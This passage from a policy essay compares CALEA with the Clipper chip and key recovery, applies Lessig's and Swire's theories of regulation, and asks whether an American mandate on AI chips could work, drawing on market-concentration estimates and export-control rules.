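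Three associations representing mobile, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reconsider. On 20 November 2025 it voted two to one to revoke its January ruling and withdraw the proposed rules (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025). The new majority argued that the ruling covered the whole network, although Section 105 mentions only interceptions within a carrier's switching premises. It also argued that many of the precautions protected stored data, although courts have taken "interception" to mean capturing communications as they travel. Finally, it said that the FCC could enforce only the rules it had made under CALEA, and that enforcing the Act itself was up to the courts.

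The first reason is strong because the limit to switching premises is in the text of the Act. The FCC's claim that the January ruling was ineffective is less convincing. It objected that the ruling imposed the same vague duty on all carriers, whatever their size, and did not tell them which weaknesses to fix first. But in the same order it acknowledged that the hackers had used known flaws, and that intruders were still exploiting some of them. Fixing known flaws was one of the precautions singled out in the January ruling.

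The FCC preferred voluntary cooperation. Carriers told it that they had sped up software repairs, reviewed who could log in remotely and shared more information about threats. Gomez disagreed with the majority in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), arguing that the attack had shown that companies had few incentives to fix the weaknesses behind it.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the improvements. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give her security reviews by the company Mandiant and had stopped Mandiant from releasing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that AT&T declined to comment and Verizon did not immediately respond. The refusal left Congress relying on the companies' own assurances, much as the auditors had twenty years earlier, though it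 does not show that the companies' networks were insecure.

In September 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill to set out recommended security practices for carriers, with independent certification. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, so carriers could decline to have their security certified, while CALEA would still require them to keep their networks open to wiretaps.

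## Which differences explain the two outcomes?

CALEA probably succeeded where Clipper failed because it put wiretap access inside a service that almost everyone already used, whereas Clipper and key recovery depended on people choosing a product. Congress was also willing to compel the carriers because the FBI had reduced its demands to roughly the help that carriers had long given. The small number of switch makers made the law easier to carry out, but other cases show that having only a few large firms in an industry does not guarantee a mandate, and that firms sometimes adopt a feature without one.

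### Seven differences and three programmes

The table sets out seven factors that could explain the outcomes.

| Factor | Clipper | Key recovery | CALEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | None | None at home; an export condition for stronger encryption | A duty on every carrier, and on switch makers to supply the features |
| Number of firms | One company sold a full product | About 50 companies in the export scheme by April 1998 | About 1,400 carriers or more, supplied mainly by five switch makers |
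| Existing regulator | None with power over private buyers | The Commerce Department, for exports only | The FCC and state regulators |
| Who paid | The buyer; the government paid for the escrow offices | Software companies and their customers | The government for older equipment, usually the carrier for newer equipment |
| Did users choose the feature? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switching to a substitute | Easy: another encryption device, or none | Easy: software without key recovery | Hard: customers had to leave the public telephone network, though they could add encryption |
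| How much the government wanted | A new device at both ends of a call, with spare keys in government hands | Redesigned products, and agents who could release a key within two hours | Continued access to calls that carriers had long been able to tap |

Clipper and CALEA differ in all seven rows of the table, so any one of those factors, or any combination of them, could explain the different outcomes. That makes 127 possible explanations, and the two programmes fit all of them equally well. To isolate the effect of compulsion, a historian would need two programmes that differed only in whether they were compulsory, and the government never tried a compulsory Clipper.

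The closest thing to a voluntary CALEA was the joint committee of telephone companies and the FBI. The House Judiciary Committee thought this arrangement inadequate, but the House committee was arguing for its own bill, and Congress did not wait to see what cooperation could achieve.

Key recovery is less useful for explaining the outcomes than a third case normally would be, because it resembled Clipper on most of the factors compared and also failed. But it did have a regulator and a legal incentive, so those two factors were not enough when customers could easily get an alternative.

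Having few firms to deal with does not guarantee success either. Clipper had only one supplier, the company that had once run the national telephone system, and still failed.

The two outcomes are hard to compare. Clipper failed because few people bought it, while CALEA succeeded in the sense that Congress passed it and carriers could not refuse it. CALEA did poorly on landlines for more than a decade if judged by how many switches could carry out a compliant wiretap.

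That weakness allows a closer comparison within CALEA, between landline and mobile carriers, which were under the same law and the same regulator. In the Inspector General's 2004 count, mobile switches were twice as likely as landline switches to have the wiretap software. Funding explains only part of this difference. The FBI estimated that mobile carriers had activated the software on far more of their newer switches than their older ones, which fits the idea that carriers waited for public money before changing old equipment. But landline carriers had activated it on few switches of either age. Police demand may explain more, since by then most wiretaps were on mobile phones.

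### Lessig's theory of regulating through intermediaries

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, developed a theory of regulation that covers both Clipper and CALEA. *About this Issue* (2009), Cato Unbound's introduction to a debate on his book *Code*, says the book greatly influenced academics, activists and programmers but had little influence in Washington.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argues that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture means the physical world as people find or build it. A wall, for example, stops people from seeing into a room whether or not the law forbids them to look. On computer networks, hardware and software constrain people in the same way, and Lessig calls them "code". A government that struggles to control behaviour directly can require changes to the code that make the behaviour easier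 to control.

*Code 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) calls CALEA a classic example of regulating by changing a technology's design. When wiretapping became harder, Congress could have increased criminal penalties or paid for more investigators, but it changed the design of the telephone network instead. Lessig thinks this method works well with telephone companies because there are few of them and the government can check fairly easily whether they have complied. He calls such companies "regulable intermediaries".

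Lessig describes Clipper as less direct than CALEA. The government used a subsidy to influence what companies made and hoped the market would then influence what people used. He blames Clipper's failure on doubts about the chip's quality, the secrecy of its development, and opposition to any encryption scheme directed by a government, especially the US government.

He then considers the alternative that the FBI wanted in 1997, an order to the makers of encryption products. He sees three advantages in it:

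1. It would not directly restrict anyone's use of encryption, so it would be less open to a constitutional challenge than a ban.
2. Companies could compete to find the best product that met the rule, whereas a subsidy favours one design.
3. The government would have to regulate only the makers, who are far fewer than the users.

Lessig does not expect such rules to stop everyone. He points out that locks are useful even though people can pick them. His best evidence comes from export controls. Anyone with technical knowledge could find strong encryption on the internet, but companies such as Netscape and IBM were not going to break American law to sell it. The controls therefore held back encryption in the products most people used. Froomkin, in *Lessons Learned Too Well*, sees a similar pattern in later rules on online anonymity, arguing that "choke-point regulation", combined with identity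 checks and duties to keep data, has made anonymity very difficult in practice.

The broad pattern of the three programmes fits Lessig's theory, but some details do not. He thought it relatively easy to check whether telephone companies had complied, but in the year his book appeared, neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many switches complied. CALEA also covered well over a thousand telephone companies, not the few his theory describes. The five main switch makers fit his description much better, and CALEA directly required them to supply the features carriers needed.

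Lessig's explanation of Clipper is also incomplete. He describes a plan to make Clipper the cheapest technology, but the government's order was small and the price never fell, so this was a weak test of whether a subsidy could work. A much larger subsidy might have increased sales, though weak demand for telephone encryption would still have limited them.

Lessig identified another limit of the theory in Linux Today's *Code Is Law, An Interview With Lawrence Lessig*. He explained that open-source software weakens government control because users can replace the part that the government required. Telephone customers could not do that to a carrier's switch, but a computer user in 1997 could avoid a product with key recovery by downloading a different one. The theory therefore works best when the regulated firm keeps control of the equipment.

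The largest gap in Lessig's theory is political. In 2006 he acknowledged that the easily regulated internet he had predicted in 1999 had not arrived, and that his theory did not explain what would motivate the final push towards it. He borrowed an answer from Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, who expected a disastrous computer attack to create the political will. Lessig compared this to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although officials had drafted most of it earlier. CALEA shows that bargaining can also produce a mandate. The FBI failed with a broad bill in 1992 and succeeded with a narrow one two years later, after the bill's supporters offered the carriers money, time and control over the technical standards.

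### Swire's elephants and mice

Peter Swire, also a law professor, chaired the White House working group on encryption that prepared for the relaxation of export controls in 1999. His 1998 article on conflicts between national laws, *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, introduced a distinction between "elephants" and "mice".

Swire (2005), in *Elephants and mice revisited*, defines elephants as large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful and hard to hurt, but they cannot hide, so they will probably have to obey a law once it exists. Mice are small and mobile, so even one is hard to stop, and there is usually more than one. For example, if the authorities remove an illegal website from one server, its owner can reopen it on another or move it abroad.

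Swire used the distinction to explain why early internet enthusiasts were partly right that technology would defeat national laws. They were mostly thinking of mice, but a large company with offices, staff and bank accounts in a country could not escape that country's laws so easily.

The carriers that served most Americans were elephants in Swire's terms. Even a carrier with fewer than 100 subscribers differed from a mouse in that it could not move its lines and switches abroad. Swire's distinction therefore solves a problem in Lessig's account by explaining how the government could regulate more than a thousand carriers. The number of carriers made compliance harder to check, but it mattered less than their inability to leave.

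Some encryption software came from large American companies that were easy to regulate, such as Microsoft and Netscape. But a customer who disliked their products could download an Austrian program or get strong encryption from one of hundreds of foreign suppliers. A duty on the American companies would have changed what most people received by default, but it would have had much less effect on people determined to avoid it, including the criminals the FBI was most worried about.

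Swire's distinction concerns what happens "once laws are enacted", so it doesn't explain why Congress compelled telephone companies but not software companies. It also doesn't account for elephants using their power before a law passes, as Bill Gates and other executives did when they went to Washington in 1997, or complying slowly afterward. The carriers accepted CALEA's authority but obtained extensions that moved the deadline from 1998 to 2006.

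Clipper is even harder to explain this way. AT&T was an elephant and it cooperated, even withdrawing its DES model in favour of Clipper. The plan failed because ordinary buyers did not buy the phones. They could avoid Clipper without being mobile or breaking any law, because nothing obliged them to buy an encrypted telephone.

### What each programme cost per telephone line

CALEA's cost was very small when spread over all telephone users. If the 138 million lines of 1991 grew by 3 per cent a year, there were about 151 million in 1994, and the $500 million that Congress authorised came to:

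*$500 million ÷ 151 million lines = about $3.30 per line*

An encrypted Clipper call needed two devices, which the FBI had expected to buy for about $1,000 each. The table compares these sums with the industry's highest estimate of CALEA's cost before it passed and with the price difference between a blank and a programmed Clipper chip.

| Cost | One line or device | Both ends of a call |
|---|---|---|
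| CALEA: $500 million in federal money | $3.30 | $6.60 |
| CALEA: industry's highest estimate, $5 billion | $33 | $66 |
| Clipper: the whole device | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Clipper: the escrow feature in the chip | $16 | $32 |

The cost of giving the government access differed much less between Clipper and CALEA than the total cost did. Clipper's escrow feature added only about $16 per device, not counting the escrow offices. If the industry's highest estimate of CALEA's cost, $5 billion, was right, access cost more per line under CALEA. A pair of Clipper devices cost $2,000, which was about 300 times CALEA's federal funding for two lines and about 30 times the industry's highest estimate for two lines, but that price also included encryption.

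The price of access therefore does not explain the outcomes. More importantly, telephone customers never had to decide whether wiretap access was worth $3.30. They paid for it through their taxes, and perhaps later through slightly higher telephone bills. A Clipper customer had to spend $1,000 on a product that few businesses wanted, then find someone else who had also bought one.

CALEA was also cheap per line because many lines shared each switch. The 2004 audit counted 14,677 landline switches. If those switches served 151 million lines, each served about 10,000 on average, and one software change could cover every line on a switch. This estimate is rough because the two counts are ten years apart. By contrast, $500 million would have bought 500,000 Clipper devices, enough for one line in 300. A device for every line would have cost about $151 billion.

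The government could afford to pay for much of CALEA because the wiretapping feature was inside the network. That location also meant users could not refuse the feature, so "who pays" is hard to treat as a separate cause.

### Four cases that combine the factors differently

Other attempts to build official requirements into technology combine the factors in ways that Clipper and CALEA did not.

| Case | Legal duty | Firms involved | Could users avoid the feature? | Outcome |
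|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI plan for internet services, 2010–2013 | Proposed but never enacted | A few very large services and many small ones | Yes, by using a small or foreign service | No mandate |
| Tracking codes in colour printers | None in public law | A small group of manufacturers | Only with difficulty | Wide adoption |
| Copy controls in digital audio recorders, from 1992 | Yes | A small group of electronics companies | Yes, by using another way to record | Manufacturers complied, but the recorders sold poorly |
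| British order to Apple, from 2025 | Yes | One company | Yes, by storing backups elsewhere | Apple withdrew an encryption option in Britain and went to court |

Each of these cases differs from both Clipper and CALEA in more than one factor, so they cannot prove what caused either outcome. They can still show whether a factor was enough by itself, or whether a programme could succeed without it.

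### The FBI's plan for internet services

By 2010 Americans were communicating through e-mail, social networks and internet calling services that CALEA did not fully cover. That September, the press reported that the Obama administration was preparing a bill to change this. The bill would have required services that encrypted messages to be able to unscramble them. Foreign services with American customers would have needed a U.S. office that could carry out wiretaps, and developers of software that connected users directly would have had to redesign it.

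In February 2011 Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, warned a House subcommittee of a growing gap between the surveillance courts could authorise and what companies could deliver. By the spring of 2013 the plan had changed to fining companies that failed to carry out wiretap orders, while giving them more freedom to decide how to comply. The White House never sent Congress a bill.

A few large companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, handled much of this communication. The FBI still failed to get a mandate, which suggests that market concentration is not enough to produce one. Lessig had argued that internet telephone companies such as Skype and Vonage could be regulated because a company's value depends partly on showing that it obeys the law. That incentive may lead companies to obey an existing law, but it did not help the FBI get a new one.

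In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband and some internet telephone companies under a power that Congress had given it eleven years earlier. The later plan needed a new law, so opponents had many more chances to stop it. This contrast suggests that having a regulator is an important factor, provided that the regulator already has the necessary power.

The contrast also reflects the 2010 plan's broader requirements. CALEA did not make carriers keep keys to their customers' messages, while the 2010 plan would have required encrypted services to keep a way of unscrambling them. That was closer to the key recovery law that Congress had declined to pass in 1997. The effect of these broader requirements is hard to separate from the effect of needing a new law, because the FBI needed one to get more than CALEA offered.

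Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, made such a law much harder to propose, but they cannot explain why the plan had not reached Congress in the nearly three years before then.

Susan Crawford, a law professor whom Lessig quotes, had expected the mandate to spread further without new laws. The Justice Department had advised companies to ask for guidance before launching a service they believed CALEA did not cover. Crawford took this to mean that companies might need official permission to design many kinds of online service. If the advice had had the effect she feared, the FBI would have had less reason to ask for a new law in 2010.

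### Tracking codes in colour printers

Many colour laser printers mark every page with a pattern of tiny yellow dots that are barely visible without magnification or blue light. In 2005 EFF decoded the pattern from a Xerox printer and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Investigators can use such codes to trace a counterfeit banknote to the machine that printed it. No published American law required the codes, but the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, acknowledged that some manufacturers had agreed to add them.

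The printer codes show that a government can sometimes get a feature widely adopted without a public mandate. Like Clipper, they were formally voluntary and involved few manufacturers. The main difference was what buyers had to do. People who bought a colour printer got the tracking code with it, usually without knowing. The code added little or nothing to the price, did not noticeably affect the page, and worked even if nobody else owned a similar printer. A Clipper customer had to want a telephone encryption device, and the person at the other end of the call needed one too.

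This supports user choice as an explanation of Clipper's failure and suggests adding demand for the underlying product as an eighth factor in the comparison. AT&T kept Clipper out of its product literature, but hiding a feature helps only if people want the rest of the product, and few wanted a $1,295 telephone encryption device with or without escrow.

The number of firms probably mattered too, because a quiet agreement is easier to reach with a few manufacturers than with hundreds. The manufacturers also had a reason to cooperate, since governments might have restricted colour copying if it had made counterfeiting easy. It is hard to judge how voluntary the agreements were without knowing their terms. The case may make secret cooperation look more successful than it usually is, because companies' private refusals to add features are unlikely to become public.

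### Copy controls in digital audio recorders

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is the closest American equivalent to a mandatory Clipper chip. It required makers and importers of consumer digital audio recorders to include a copy control, but consumers could still choose not to buy the recorders.

Record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music. Under the standard system, a recorder checked for markers in the digital signal. The owner could copy an original recording any number of times, but the recorder marked each copy so that other recorders would not copy it. Manufacturers also paid a royalty of 2 per cent on each recorder, within limits, and blank tapes and discs carried a royalty of 3 per cent. In return, the Act protected manufacturers from copyright lawsuits over these recorders and consumers from lawsuits over using them to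 copy music non-commercially. As with CALEA, the industry accepted a technical duty in exchange for something valuable.

Manufacturers built the control into their consumer recorders, but Americans bought few of them. Digital audio tape sold mainly to professionals, whose equipment the Act exempted. Philips abandoned its digital cassette in 1996. Sony's MiniDisc never became a mass-market product in the United States, though it sold well in Japan with the same kind of copy control.

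The Japanese sales suggest that copy control was not the main reason so few Americans bought the recorders. The recorders were expensive, and compact discs and ordinary cassettes already served most people well. The law could require copy control in every recorder, but it could not create demand for them. If Congress had required escrow in every telephone encryption device in 1993, the result might have been the same, with every device complying and hardly anyone owning one.

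Substitutes then made the mandate less important. The Act did not cover ordinary computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. People moved to computers and MP3 players. CALEA had a similar gap for internet services, but customers could not replace the telephone network nearly as quickly.

### The British order to Apple

The British government has used a legal power against Apple, a single company that is easy to identify. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which, like CALEA, requires a communications company to have the technical means to help with surveillance when the authorities have permission. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that the notice does not itself authorise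 any surveillance.

The British power goes further in two ways. The home secretary can impose a notice on one company in secret, after consulting it and getting a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice can also require the company to remove encryption it has applied.

The dispute concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' backups, so it can decrypt the backups in response to a lawful request. Customers who turn on an option called Advanced Data Protection keep the only keys, so Apple cannot read their backups even if it receives a warrant.

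Britain issued its first notice in January 2025, and in February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that a tribunal document described duties covering iCloud users worldwide. The document was based on "assumed facts", which let the judges discuss the case without confirming the order. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* quotes Apple's statement that it has never built a back door and never will.

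Britain dropped the first notice after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, then issued a second that covered only British customers. Reports disagree on whether the second notice came in September 2025 or July 2026. By early August 2026, the tribunal had told two campaign groups, including Liberty, about a new complaint from Apple (Liberty, 2026).

On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice and rejected the government's argument that saying so would harm national security. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the judges decided only whether the public could know that the notice existed, not whether it was lawful or how many of its details to publish.

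According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026), Apple argues in its challenge that Britain cannot order the interception of communications abroad, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers, and that the government has treated Apple differently from its competitors. Apple also argues more broadly that any form of access would weaken security for all users, as Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

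Britain had only one firm to regulate and could use legal compulsion, but it got only part of what it wanted. Apple still has keys to the backups of British customers who cannot turn on the stronger encryption, and it can use those keys when it receives a lawful request. As Swire would expect of an elephant, Apple did not ignore British law. But it responded by withdrawing a feature and going to court, and it denies having built any back door.

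Swire also pointed out that elephants are often subject to the laws of several countries, so disputes depend on whose rules apply. American pressure helped reduce a worldwide demand to one that covers British users. Congress did not face this problem in 1994 because CALEA dealt with networks inside the United States. The case therefore supports the view that it matters how much a government demands, and shows that a demand may become harder to enforce when it affects customers in other countries.

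The outcome could still change. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* says a final hearing is expected in 2027. Until then the notice stands, and Apple's British customers remain without Advanced Data Protection.

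## Is the AI chip industry placed as the telephone carriers were?

The AI chip industry is only partly in the position the carriers were in. American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips that buyers outside China can get, so those buyers would find it hard to avoid a required feature. But Nvidia, the largest designer, has little control over its chips once it sells them, and many of its customers are abroad. Buyers in China, the country American lawmakers most want to keep the chips from, have already turned mainly to Chinese suppliers.

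### How a chip reaches a data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs an AI model's many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators mainly for sale, while Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon its Trainium chips mostly for their own data centres. The other hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, now design chips too, as Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes.

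Designers depend on other companies long before a chip is finished. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes how Google gets its TPUs. Google decides on the overall architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Google then buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom and a smaller rival, Marvell, have about 95 per cent of the business of helping other companies design their own AI chips.

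TSMC makes the hyperscalers' chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's main products. IBTimes Australia's *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced contract manufacturing at nearly 90 per cent, but names no source. There are exceptions, such as a chip Samsung makes for Nvidia that speeds up AI models' answers, according to the Taiwanese news report *TrendForce：2030年ASIC將占整體AI server的出貨比例近40%* (UDN, 2026).

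Accelerators also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is now so scarce that Nvidia orders it years ahead. The company's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

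Other companies then build the chips into servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's complete servers brought in only about 20 per cent of its data centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the other servers. Nvidia's direct customer may therefore be an assembler, and the chip may also pass through a distributor before it reaches the company that runs it. That company may rent it to someone else.

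### How concentrated chip design is

Nvidia's share of the market depends heavily on what is counted. The broadest count of chips comes from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts next year's shipments and gives growth rates. Together these imply that Nvidia should ship about 7.7 million of 15.8 million chips in 2026, or 49 per cent, and Google about 3.4 million, or 22 per cent.

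Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents so that powerful chips count for more than weak ones. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. One of Google's latest TPUs equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure. The conversion relies on specifications, which may not match how chips perform in practice. Most of the shipment estimates could also be off by half in either direction.

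Nvidia's lead is larger on this measure. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total for five designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, 132,000.

Nvidia's share would probably be even higher by revenue, because it charges outside customers a large profit margin while Google gets its own TPUs at closer to cost. Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Published estimates of Nvidia's market share, about 70 per cent (Tom's Hardware) and 80 to 85 per cent (IBTimes Australia), may refer to revenue, but neither article specifies the measure.

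The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It runs from almost zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly, and the American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For computing power, the five designers' shares give:

*65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² = about 4,800*

For chips shipped in 2026, Nvidia and Google alone contribute:

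*48.8² + 21.7² = about 2,850*

The remaining 29.5 per cent would add almost nothing to the index if many small firms shared it, and about 870 if one firm held it all. The index for units is therefore between 2,850 and 3,720, and probably near the lower end, since AMD, Amazon and others share the remainder. If Nvidia has 80 per cent of revenue, its share alone adds 6,400 to the index for revenue.

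Chip design is highly concentrated by any of these measures, but it is becoming less so when measured by units shipped. On 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES lowered its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 share to 33.1 per cent, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). DIGITIMES expected Google to ship more than 8 million of 26 million chips and Amazon more than 3 million. These forecast shares give an index of roughly 2,200 to 2,450.

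### How the chips spread out among owners

Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It found that Google had the most, mainly because of its own TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. With a world total of about 20 million, the 71 per cent figure implies that Google had about 5 million, or a quarter of the total. The five companies' shares contribute about 1,230 to the concentration index, and the total is at most about 1,370 if nobody else owned more than Oracle.

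| Stage | What the shares measure | Largest company | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing, early 2026 | Not specified | TSMC, nearly 90% | About 8,000 |
| Chip design, late 2025 | Computing power shipped | Nvidia, 65.5% | About 4,800 |
| Chip design, 2026 | Units shipped | Nvidia, 49% | 2,850–3,720 |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Computing power owned | Google, about 25% | 1,230–1,370 |

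The last row is approximate because Epoch AI infers ownership from company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out smuggled chips and treats a cloud company as the owner of everything it rents out. Counting users as well would show the chips spread among more parties, since one data centre can serve thousands of customers.

Nvidia's own sales are also spreading beyond the hyperscalers, which accounted for $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Sales to all other data centre customers, including industrial companies and smaller cloud firms known as neoclouds, almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion. The reported growth rates imply that these customers' share of data centre revenue rose from about 31 per cent to 44 per cent over the year. They are also harder to track than five giant companies.

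The telephone industry of 1994 was less concentrated than this nationally. Seven equal companies serving every American line would have given an index of about 1,430, and the seven regional companies did not serve every line. But a household could usually get a line from only one local company, so the market was close to a monopoly for the customer. This lack of local choice mattered more for CALEA than the national figure, because customers could not escape the wiretap feature by changing supplier.

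### A company that sells the equipment

A telephone carrier still owned and ran the switch when a wiretap order arrived, but Nvidia no longer owns or runs a chip after selling it. The buyer decides where the server stands, whether it connects to the internet and, in many cases, when to update its software.

Nvidia's closest counterparts in 1994 were therefore the switch makers. Although CALEA bound both the switch makers and the carriers, much of the wiretap software stayed off for years. A rule that bound only chip designers would impose no duty like the carriers', unless the designer kept some control over the chip after the sale.

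Google and Amazon are closer to the carriers because they run most of the chips they design. Together they accounted for about 26 per cent of the computing power the five designers shipped in late 2025. But Google is now moving towards Nvidia's business model. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, quotes Google's finance chief telling investors that the company delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the revenue from these sales should arrive in 2027. More of Google's chips will be in other companies' hands as its market share grows.

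The law can still govern how a chip is used after its sale, even if the designer cannot. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence to supply such a data centre if the centre rents these companies more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so a data centre that later starts renting that much power to Chinese companies needs permission.

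The rule relies partly on records that an exporter must obtain, showing how the data centre checks its customers. The exporter must treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. This gives the United States less control than it had over telephone companies, whose switches were in the country and whose staff were subject to American courts.

### Customers outside the country

CALEA applied only to networks inside the United States. The proposed chip mandate would apply to exports, so it would cover data centres abroad, including those run by American companies.

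The foreign market is hard to measure because companies often build data centres outside their home country. Estimates of China's share differ widely. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data centre revenue, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. DIGITIMES roughly estimates that the true share has been 15 to 25 per cent, which would be $16 billion to $27 billion at that quarter's level of sales. Its estimate includes chips smuggled into China, chips in data centres that Chinese companies built abroad, and foreign chips that they rented over the internet.

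American hyperscalers still own most of the world's AI computing power. They are elephants in Swire's terms and, like the regional telephone companies, could not ignore an American law. But the buyers that worry lawmakers are intermediaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, through which smugglers have sent chips to China. A small trading company there can close and reopen under another name.

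### Export licences instead of a telephone regulator

The FCC and state regulators regulated every part of a telephone company's business, from its prices to the services it had to offer. No American agency has that kind of authority over chip designers. They deal with the government mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the key recovery scheme in the 1990s under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration.

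Licensing gives BIS much power over a sale before it happens. BIS can also act quickly. It released the November rule on the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, with 60 days for comments afterwards. By contrast, the disputes over what CALEA required of a telephone switch lasted until 2002.

BIS can also control chip manufacturing and packaging, the narrowest part of the supply chain. Under the November rule, manufacturers and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and need individual approval. A foreign programmer in 1997 was free to offer encryption without key recovery, but under this rule a new foreign chip designer cannot simply have TSMC make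 a chip without the features Washington wants and sell it worldwide.

The weakness of licensing is that it changes with politics. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. The government also stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Telephone carriers complained about CALEA for years, but they could be fairly sure it would still apply when their next switch arrived.

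### China's own chips

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen sharply. The investment bank Bernstein put it at 66 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025, and expected 8 per cent in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) also cites a higher figure for 2025 from the Chinese news site Guancha, which counted 2.2 million Nvidia chips out of 4 million, or 55 per cent, and 812,000 from Huawei. Both sources show a decline. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, now expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2026, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. In December 2025 it had expected only about half.

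Chinese companies do not appear to have replaced everything they used to buy. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese chips to grow by a little more than 83 per cent. If those chips were 45 per cent of the market in 2025, that growth would bring them to about 82 per cent of the 2025 total. They would then make up 90 per cent of the new market only if the whole market shrank by about 8 per cent. On these figures, assuming that both count chips, Chinese buyers are getting fewer accelerators than before, apart from any that they smuggle or rent abroad.

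Chinese chips also seem to be weaker. Guancha's count implies that Huawei shipped about 203,000 chips a quarter in 2025, and its shipments in the last quarter had the computing power of 132,000 H100s. Its average chip would then be about two-thirds as powerful as an H100, though this estimate is rough because it combines two sources and assumes steady shipments. If the computing power Huawei ships also grew by 83 per cent, it would still be only about a twelfth of what Nvidia shipped per quarter at the end of 2025.

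### China's complaint about the H20

In 2025, Washington blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export limits. The H20 had brought in about 13 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. Soon after sales became legal again, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

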